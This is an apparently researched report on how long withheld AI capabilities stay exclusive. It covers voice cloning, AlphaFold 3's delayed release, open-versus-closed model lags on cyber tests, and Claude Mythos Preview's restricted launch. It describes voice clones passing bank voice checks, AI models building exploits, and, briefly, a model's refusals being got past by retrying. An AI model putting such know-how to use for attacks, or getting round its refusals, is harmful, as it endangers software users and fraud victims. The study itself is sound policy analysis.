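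The quality of these systems is harder to establish than their release dates. OpenVoice's developers published samples but no numerical comparisons with other systems, arguing that differences in training and test data would make such comparisons unfair. The best evidence comes from F5-TTS, which scored 0.66 for likeness on a test made from audiobook recordings, where real speech scored 0.69. The scores are not directly comparable with Voicebox's because the test and the scoring method differed slightly, but both systems came fairly close to real speech. F5-TTS also learned by filling in missing speech, as Voicebox had. On this evidence, a downloadable equivalent of Voicebox arrived after about 16 months, with help from the method Meta had published.

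Microsoft had kept VALL-E private for over two years when, in August 2025, it released VibeVoice, an open-weight system that could clone voices and generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. Less than two weeks later it disabled the project's code page, saying that people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. Copies of the code and the largest model stayed online, so Microsoft could not withdraw the system.

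### Voice Engine was late

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and announced it publicly on 29 March 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model had powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a service for software developers since November 2023. Both offered only preset voices, which OpenAI had made from actors' recordings. Each recording for the developer service lasted just 15 seconds. OpenAI had also been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023.

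OpenAI withheld the ability to add a new voice. Its *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cites the potential for misuse, particularly in an election year. A small group of partners could use the feature if they had the speaker's consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. Doctors at one partner, a health system in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using a video she had recorded for a school project. OpenAI wanted any wide release to include a check that speakers had agreed and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to imitate.

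OpenAI did not estimate when others would match Voice Engine. It wrote that people needed to understand where the technology was going "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not", which implies that somebody else would deploy it. Other voice-cloning tools were already available by then: ElevenLabs for 431 days, Tortoise for almost two years and XTTS for about six months.

ElevenLabs and Voice Engine can be compared only by impression, because OpenAI published sample recordings but no listening test or similarity score, and outsiders could not clone voices with the model to run their own tests. Willison (2024) had already made good clones from short clips with ElevenLabs, and was surprised only that OpenAI had built its flagship voices from such short samples. The comparison matters little for most kinds of fraud, since a caller impersonating someone's grandson over a bad phone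 line does not need the best model.

The most prominent election deception of this kind also came before the announcement. GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* reports that on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's residents received a robocall. It imitated President Biden and urged them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The magician told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs, and that the job took under 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes that the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February. OpenAI announced its restriction seven weeks later. Its worry about elections was well founded, but withholding Voice Engine could not stop people who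 were already using another voice-cloning tool.

### Did restraint still limit the scale?

A defender of OpenAI could still argue that a large provider matters even when small ones exist. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by late 2023. Voice Engine would also have been cheap, at $15 per million characters of text according to documents seen by TechCrunch, compared with about $110 on one of ElevenLabs' standard plans. Adding cheap voice cloning to a product that so many people already used would probably have led many of them to try it casually, and some would have abused it.

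This reply is stronger for some crimes than for others. The New Hampshire caller needed only one recording, which an automatic dialler played to thousands of people, so the price of generating speech hardly mattered. The caller also faked the number on recipients' screens so that the call seemed to come from a former state party chair, and the commission later fined the consultant $6 million for this. In 2019, Clark had suggested making telephone numbers harder to fake as one defence against scams with synthetic voices, and this defence works whichever company's model made the recording.

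Price matters more when each victim hears a different message, as in a long conversation with a supposed relative. OpenAI's restraint may have kept costs up for a while here, though less so for anyone able to install a free system. *Not My Voice!*, a study of incidents involving generated speech, reports a growing number of swatting attacks in the United States, another crime that requires few calls. Attackers use synthetic voices in calls to the police that shut down schools and hospitals or send officers to force their way into somebody's home.

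OpenAI's restraint also did little to set a standard for the market. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six commercial services, including ElevenLabs, lacked basic safeguards against cloning a voice without permission. Descript was one of the two that had them, so it was possible to sell voice cloning with safeguards. By early 2026, OpenAI had taken a similar approach, offering custom voices to approved business customers, who had to supply a recording of the speaker giving consent.

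### Voice checks at banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves by phone by speaking a set phrase, which software compares with an earlier recording. OpenAI asked banks to phase this out. Of the defences it proposed, this is the one that delaying release most clearly helps, because banks need time to change their systems and each bank that does so removes a use for cloned voices.

Banks had received plenty of warning by then. Scientific American had warned of the danger to voice checks in 2017, and Wang and colleagues did so again in January 2023. A month later the journalist Joseph Cox used an ElevenLabs clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. In March 2023 a Guardian journalist did the same with an Australian government benefits line. If banks ever had time to prepare before attackers got the tools, that time had ended a year before OpenAI made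 its request.

There is little sign that the extra time made much difference. In November 2024, eight months after OpenAI's appeal, a BBC reporter used a clone of her own voice to pass the voice checks at Santander and Halifax. The banks replied that voice checks were still safer than security questions, which may be true, since criminals can often buy or guess the answers. This suggests that a bank needs a better replacement, such as confirmation in its app, ready before it drops voice checks. In July 2025 Altman told a conference at the Federal Reserve that some institutions would still move large sums based on a voiceprint, which he called "a crazy thing to still be doing".

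Neither the BBC's test nor Altman's complaint shows how many banks had already stopped using voice checks. But OpenAI set no deadline for banks to stop and did not tie a release date to their progress, so they could keep the checks without knowing when, or whether, Voice Engine would reach the public. A deadline would have given banks a stronger reason to act and let outsiders judge whether the restriction was working.

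## AlphaFold 3, 2024: a scientific model withheld for six months

AlphaFold 3 is a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, described it in the journal Nature on 8 May 2024 but did not publish code that anyone could run. Instead, they offered a free website with a daily limit. After scientists protested, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and did so on 11 November. OpenAI, by contrast, never gave a date for opening Voice Engine's custom voices to everyone.

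### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, could predict most proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences, and DeepMind published its trained parameters. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include many drugs.

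*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes the method. The user enters the sequences and a text description of any small molecule. The program looks up related sequences, because patterns in how they vary can indicate which parts of a protein touch. A large network builds a table relating every part of the complex to every other part. A diffusion model, the type of network behind Stable Diffusion, then turns random positions for all the atoms into a structure. Diffusion models can invent an orderly structure for a region that has no fixed shape. To discourage this, the researchers also trained the model on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which usually showed those regions as loose loops.

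The researchers' main test for drug research used 428 laboratory structures of proteins with small molecules attached. A prediction passed if the molecule's atoms were typically within two ångströms of their true positions, about the width of an atom. For this test, they trained a separate version on structures published before October 2019, so that its training data did not include the test structures. Kahn (2024) reports in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* that AlphaFold 3 passed 76% of the time and the best earlier software 52%.

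GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* reports that the public website allowed each user ten predictions a day, later 20, and offered small molecules only from a fixed list, so chemists could not enter new drug candidates. Nobody could use the results commercially.

### Whose reasons were they?

DeepMind gave a commercial reason for withholding the model. Its head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, told Nature that it wanted scientists to have access without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*). Isomorphic was already using the model in its research and had partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis.

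The biosecurity reason came from the journal *Nature*. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal's decisions about code take into account "the potential implications for biosecurity", according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024). She was describing general policy and did not say that AlphaFold 3 was dangerous.

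DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts about AlphaFold 3's risks. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published on launch day, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded that the model "can be safely released" and did not materially raise the risk compared with similar tools already available. They added that AlphaFold predicts structures rather than designing new proteins, and that using it well takes scientific training. Their assessment accompanied a release through a website, so it doesn't clearly apply to publishing the parameters. But DeepMind had cited safety in 2023, when, as Johnson notes, it withheld parts of AlphaMissense, a model for studying rare genetic diseases, to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

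The website's limits also fit the commercial reason better than the biosecurity one. Excluding new drug-like molecules protected Isomorphic's business and had no obvious connection to bioweapons. DeepMind gave a biosecurity reason for only one restriction, a block on a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues presented it as a trial of screening methods for more powerful future models.

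The terms of the November release reflect a third motive, competition with other model developers. According to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*, users may not train similar models on AlphaFold 3's outputs. This prohibits distillation, the shortcut OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of taking, but does not stop anyone from using the model to study a dangerous virus.

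### The protest and the promise

Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN that her colleagues were exchanging angry emails within an hour of the AlphaFold 3 paper's publication. By 11 May, they were collecting signatures for an open letter to Nature, and more than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of the month. *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, argued that readers could not check the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. One of those colleagues, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper did include pseudocode, which outlines the program's steps but can't be run on a computer.

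Nature replied in an editorial that private companies do much of the world's research and that journals should encourage them to publish it. This is a reasonable defence if the alternative was a company announcement that described no method. Critics objected that academics have to meet a stricter standard.

In response to the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic said on social media that they were working on releasing the model, including its parameters, for academic use within six months. Johnson complained that the post did not bind DeepMind and was vague about what the company would release.

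DeepMind met the deadline. Isomorphic Labs (2024) dates the release to 11 November, 187 days after the paper and exactly six months after the letter's first dated list of signatories. Nature linked to the code in an addendum to the paper on 27 November.

Johnson was right to worry about the details, however. Anyone could read the code, but researchers had to apply for the parameters, and approval took two to three days (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* adds that DeepMind grants access at its "sole discretion", only for non-commercial work, and does not let scientists train the model further. DeepMind also withheld the training code. The promise gave academics a date to plan around but did not help drug companies.

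DeepMind's promise differs from a forecast of a diffusion lag because DeepMind controlled its own release and could keep the promise, whereas the accuracy of a forecast depends on what rivals do.

### How long the copies took

Few of the outsiders' forecasts were precise enough to score. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote in May that turning the pseudocode into a program with roughly similar performance would take "months of effort". They were arguing for the code's release and gave no upper limit, but their estimate was consistent with what followed. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who had led OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2, told GEN that his group had started work on AlphaFold 3, but he gave no finishing date in that interview.

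In November 2024, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* said the group's model, OpenFold3, was expected by the end of that year. The preview came out in October 2025 and the full version in March 2026. The forecast covered less than two months, but it was wrong by about ten months for the preview and more than a year for the full version.

Other groups were much faster.

| Model | Developer | First release | Commercial use of the downloaded model at first | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
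|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu, China | August 2024 | No | Comparable, by Baidu's account |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, US startup | September 2024 | No, but its website allowed it | 77% against 76% on the small-molecule test, by Chai's account |
| Protenix | ByteDance, China | By November 2024 | No | About level, by ByteDance's account |
| Boltz-1 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | November 2024 | Yes | Comparable, by its developers' account |
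| OpenFold3 preview | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | Yes | Close, but weaker on unfamiliar small molecules |
| OpenFold3, full version | OpenFold Consortium | March 2026 | Yes | Competitive on most tasks, by the consortium's account |

An academic who wanted to download a similar model therefore waited about four months, and had one before DeepMind's own release. A drug company could also use Chai's website after four months, but it may not want to send its secret molecules to another company's server. As of 11 November, Baidu, ByteDance and Chai had not licensed their downloadable models for commercial use, according to a summary of Nature's reporting in Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024). The startup Ligo Biosciences had published a less restricted but incomplete version. A company waited a little over six months for the first strong equivalent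 it could download and use to develop drugs, Boltz-1, which came out days after DeepMind's release. Chai and ByteDance later relaxed their licences.

People who wanted to rebuild the model from scratch waited longest, until the OpenFold Consortium published its training data along with its code and parameters in March 2026, 22 months after the Nature paper.

All the accuracy claims in the table come from developers or their partners, and later evidence suggests that the early ones were somewhat generous. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3*, a 2025 paper introducing another open model, RosettaFold-3, describes the new model as narrowing a remaining gap between open versions and AlphaFold 3. In February 2026, Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’* reported that similar models had "come close to fully matching" AlphaFold 3. A lab that only needed to place drug-like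 molecules in proteins may have had a substitute after four months. If a substitute must be as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on every type of molecule, the lag was at least 21 months.

That stricter standard partly explains OpenFold3's slow progress. AlQuraishi told Understanding AI that the different types of molecule are "often in contention", so training that improves one prediction can worsen another. His team had largely reproduced AlphaFold 2 on the first training run, but the new model needed more attention and about 100 times as much generated data. By December 2025 the project had used roughly $17 million of donated computing, and AlQuraishi put the cost of the dataset alone at around $15 million. Even so, Tamarind Bio's *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding* found that the preview trailed AlphaFold 3 on the small molecules least like those in its training data. Tamarind belongs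 to the consortium, so it had no reason to exaggerate the weakness. The consortium says the full version still needs to predict better how antibodies bind to their targets.

Drug companies paid for part of this work. They had supported OpenFold since 2022 to avoid depending on Google, and AlphaFold 3's terms gave them another reason to support it. If 37 members shared the $17 million equally, each would pay about $460,000, which Understanding AI considers cheaper than licensing a commercial model.

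### What the published method gave away

The Nature paper probably did more to end DeepMind's exclusivity than the website did to preserve it. Google DeepMind's *A glimpse of the next generation of AlphaFold* (2023) had already shown much of what the model could do on 31 October 2023, ten months before Chai-1. It gave results but not the method, and nobody is known to have matched those results over the next six months. Abramson and colleagues could cite only one other general model of this kind, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, and AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate at placing small molecules. Once they had published the architecture and training procedure, several companies caught up within months. Some of those companies may have started earlier, so the paper may not fully explain their speed, but they did follow its training details.

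Isomorphic has since been more secretive. In February 2026 it described a stronger system, IsoDDE, in a 27-page report that contained little about how the system works, and the company said it had no plans to reveal more. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that "we know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the Boltz models, thinks outsiders can still improve a lot with data already available. He called IsoDDE a baseline "to match — but also to pass", but didn't say when that might happen.

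How long the restriction on AlphaFold 3 delayed access depends on what DeepMind would have done instead. If it had published the parameters for academic use in May, as scientists expected after its release of AlphaFold 2, academics would have had the model six months sooner than they did, and four months before the first good substitutes. Companies might have gained nothing, because AlphaFold 2's first licence also excluded commercial use.

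### Who paid for the delay

The restriction mostly slowed down scientists with legitimate projects. The website allowed ten predictions a day, so one user would have needed 43 days to run the 428 cases in the small-molecule test, even if the site had accepted the molecules. Dunbrack told GEN that the site suited a biologist interested in a few proteins but not researchers who develop new methods and need thousands of predictions. Outsiders had built specialised versions of AlphaFold 2 and studied when it fails, but they couldn't do this with AlphaFold 3 until they had its parameters or a rebuilt copy. Several groups also spent time and money duplicating the model, although this gave the field models that companies can use and retrain.

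There is no comparable evidence that the delay improved security. None of the published accounts identifies an attack it prevented, a defence completed during it, or a biological risk it reduced. Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, an AI model to design a more harmful pathogen or toxin, so there was little visible misuse for a delay to prevent. DeepMind might have learned something about screening from blocking viral sequences, but the block applied only to the website. It could not stop people from running those sequences on their own computers, using Chai-1 or HelixFold3 from September 2024 and AlphaFold 3 itself from November.

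## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, as measured

Most claims that another model had matched AlphaFold 3 came from the competing model's developers. For language models, several outside groups now run the same tests on open-weight and closed models and estimate the gap in months. Forecasters can therefore start from a record of how long earlier leads lasted, which OpenAI did not have when it planned GPT-2's release.

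### Counting the months

The usual method is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well as the new open one, and count the time between the two releases. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the gap as

gap = *D* − *T*,

where *D* is the open model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score.

A lag counted back from today grows until someone publishes a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on the Progress Index, a combined score from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag on release day was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because nobody had published a better open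 model. A comparison that mixes lags counted on release day with lags counted back from today can therefore show a trend that isn't there.

By the release-day count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Each figure is the age of the newest closed model that the open model matched on its release. Llama 3.1 also matched GPT-4, which was 16 months old. A laboratory deciding how long to withhold a new model needs a figure like the one for GPT-4, which measures the time from a given closed model's release until an open model matches it.

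### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only the ability to find and exploit security flaws. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models: GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a program to see how it works or attacking a website. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months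 older, at all four difficulty levels. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks.

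AISI concluded that open models trail by 4 to 7 months. The range reflects GLM-5.2's lag on two kinds of test, 4 months on the short tasks and 7 on the network, not a margin of error. Both figures are for GLM-5.2, since V4-Pro was at least seven months behind on the network. AISI calls its network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The networks had no defenders fighting back, so a model that does well on them might still fail against a well-protected company.

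For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap seems to have narrowed, but the earlier figure comes from internal tests, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison is fair.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although that helps only if some attempts get further than average. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12; Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

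V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusals, so they hardly affected the testing. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated both open models because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reached a compatible verdict on GLM-5.2, judging it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

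In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched models from before those jumps, so AISI says its result does not predict whether future open models will make similar jumps.

### Other measurements of cyber ability

Epoch AI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It notes that most of them measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on the index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that it was level with closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*.

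| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, selected users) | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October | 171 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months and AISI's of 4 to 7 were measured from different dates, so comparing them does not show that the gap had started to widen. Epoch AI counted back from October, while AISI counted from each open model's release. GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August, about five months after GPT-5.4, which it beat, and about four months after the first closed models to score above it. On AISI's basis, the lag was four to five months. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

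Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured models' cyber ability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes in half of attempts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study involved ten security professionals and gave Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex horizons of about three hours. Among models released since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5 trailed closed models by 5.7 months as well.

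The two figures are equal by coincidence, but the coincidence helps explain what the lag means. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, a model whose horizon is *H*ₒ trails one whose horizon is *H*꜀ by

lag = *d* × log₂(*H*꜀ / *H*ₒ).

A lag of one doubling time means that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the trend for closed models would suggest. AISI estimated a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months for the period before Mythos Preview, whichever single model it left out. At that pace, a model with half the horizon is four or five months behind. When closed models improve faster, the same gap in ability amounts to fewer months.

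Time horizons also depend heavily on how much text a model may produce. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million on the tasks it had failed, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. By the formula, that increase equals ten months of progress, longer than any lag measured here. A comparison is fair only if both models get the same token limit, and even then it may not hold for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

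### Kimi K3

Moonshot opened its hosted service for Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their assessment on 23 July, before the weights were available. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Exploiting each flaw involves several stages, from triggering a fault to taking full control.

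Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model. The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest stages, but its safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or carrying out attacks.

The same model looked much closer on general ability. Raschka's 95 days run from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, to the publication of the open model's weights. So within about three months an open model had matched the general score of a frontier model from April, but it scored less than half as much as the leading American models on exploits. A laboratory that withholds a model because of its cyber ability shouldn't use a general index to estimate how long that ability will stay exclusive. The 32% score is also hard to convert into a lag in months, because that requires knowing when closed models first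 scored 32% on these flaws.

### Epoch AI's general estimates since 2024

Epoch AI has estimated the overall gap between open and closed models several times, using different methods. In November 2024 it reported that the best open model trailed by about a year. A year later it estimated an average lag of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025. Both estimates cover 2023 and most of 2024, so a narrowing gap cannot fully explain the difference between them.

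For the later estimate, Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open scores over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines, meaning the time lag, over every score they both covered. An open model counted as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 and counted as matching GPT-4, which had scored 126 about 14 months earlier. Llama 3.1 rated level with the best closed model, leaving no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini.

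The average lag of 3.5 months had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. That interval describes uncertainty about the average and is little help in predicting the next lag. GPT-4's lead of 14 months was far outside it, as was Llama 3.1's brief parity. Anyone who had used the average to predict how long GPT-4 would stay ahead would have been wrong by more than ten months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI changed the method again. For each day from January to May, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge this, it refitted the index many times on randomly resampled test results and counted the open model as a match if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright. The definition of a match can therefore account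 for much of the difference between a "four-month" and a "six-month" gap.

Epoch AI has mostly published measurements, but some of its statements can be scored as forecasts. In October 2025 it said the gap was probably smaller than it looked, because several newer open models had too few test results to receive a score. It expected two of them, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, to improve on DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had scored 140.8, slightly below R1's 142.2, though the margins of error overlap widely. Epoch was still right that the gap had looked too large, since a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025 had by then scored 145.8.

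TIME's coverage of the November 2024 report suggested that the gap might shrink if Meta released its next model, Llama 4, openly. Meta did so in April 2025, and Epoch AI's next estimates of the gap were lower. But the open model Epoch AI rated highest that autumn came from DeepSeek, so the decrease was largely not due to Llama 4.

### Why the figures differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on yaroslavvb's general index, four months behind on AISI's short tasks and nearly seven behind on the simulated network. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September 2026 the best open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. AISI's trends report put the general gap at four to eight months, but AISI took that figure from other organisations' data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

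Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks, whose questions they have not seen, and suspects that their developers push harder for high scores on public ones. If so, lags measured on public tests are too short. AISI was reluctant to optimise its set-up for the open models, which lengthens its measured lag, though it expects this effect to be small.

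Nearly all these studies count from release dates because training dates are usually secret. Llama 3.1 trailed GPT-4 by 16 months counting from GPT-4's release, but by at least 22 months counting from the end of GPT-4's training. Staged release also shortens the measured lag, because it delays the start of the count. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and an open equivalent appears in July. If the laboratory releases its model in February, the measured lag is five months. If it waits until May, the lag is two months, and its rivals appear faster although their speed has not changed.

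These measurements omit some closed models. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI likewise notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. But its cyber index includes Mythos Preview, which went only to selected users, so Raschka and Epoch AI measure the lag from different kinds of release.

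The lag also depends on who can run the open model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a model with 750 billion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, its files take up 750 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the frontier within a year, which is a better estimate than four months for somebody working at home. Commey therefore separates three quantities: the lag between release dates (the only one AISI measured), the time a given actor needs to get an adequate substitute, and the time until somebody carries out an attack or installs a defence.

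An attacker may also not need a model that matches the frontier. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to open a web page for the attacker to read their files. GLM-5.3 could do this despite being months behind on Epoch AI's index, so keeping better models closed already no longer protected anyone against this use.

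### After a sudden jump

An average of past lags is most useful when closed and open models improve steadily at the same rate. Suppose both gain two points a month on some index and open models are eight points behind, a lag of four months. Then a closed model comes out that is six points better than the last. The next day, the usual method still gives four months, because the best open model still matches the same earlier closed model. But the new model is 14 points ahead, and at the old pace open models will need seven months to reach it.

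The best closed score on Epoch AI's cyber index rose by eight points between GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, then by only six more by October. AISI's study appeared three months after the April jump, but it measured lags against models released no later than February. Using those lags to predict when someone would match Mythos Preview assumes that the jump was no harder to copy than the ordinary progress before it.

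Open models can improve suddenly too. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pre-training. Z.ai made those gains in about two months. DeepSeek had caught up with o1 in much the same way. The past average lag may be too long an estimate when an improvement comes from a method that rivals can apply to models they already have, and is more likely to be too short when the improvement needs a much larger training run.

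A forecaster who ignored AISI's warning and added 4 to 7 months to April would have predicted that an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. Whether that was right depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, wrote on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On Epoch AI's index, however, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview in late October, and no open model scored higher than GLM-5.3.

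By then closed models had advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. On a test like this, models can go from never succeeding to always succeeding within a generation, and the average lag on easier tests is a poor guide to when an open model will succeed.

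## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: early access for cyber defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected companies and software maintainers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their code before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI had never given a numerical estimate of the diffusion lag for GPT-2 or Voice Engine, but Anthropic's staff gave several for Mythos Preview and outsiders added more, so this case has the best record of forecasts.

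### Why Anthropic withheld it

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not specifically train to hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work. To find flaws, they put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then searched the highest-rated files, reading the code and running the program to test their guesses. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

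A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and uses the number 65,535 to mark positions that belong to no slice. A frame with 65,536 slices has a real slice with that number, so the program treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes data where it shouldn't. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

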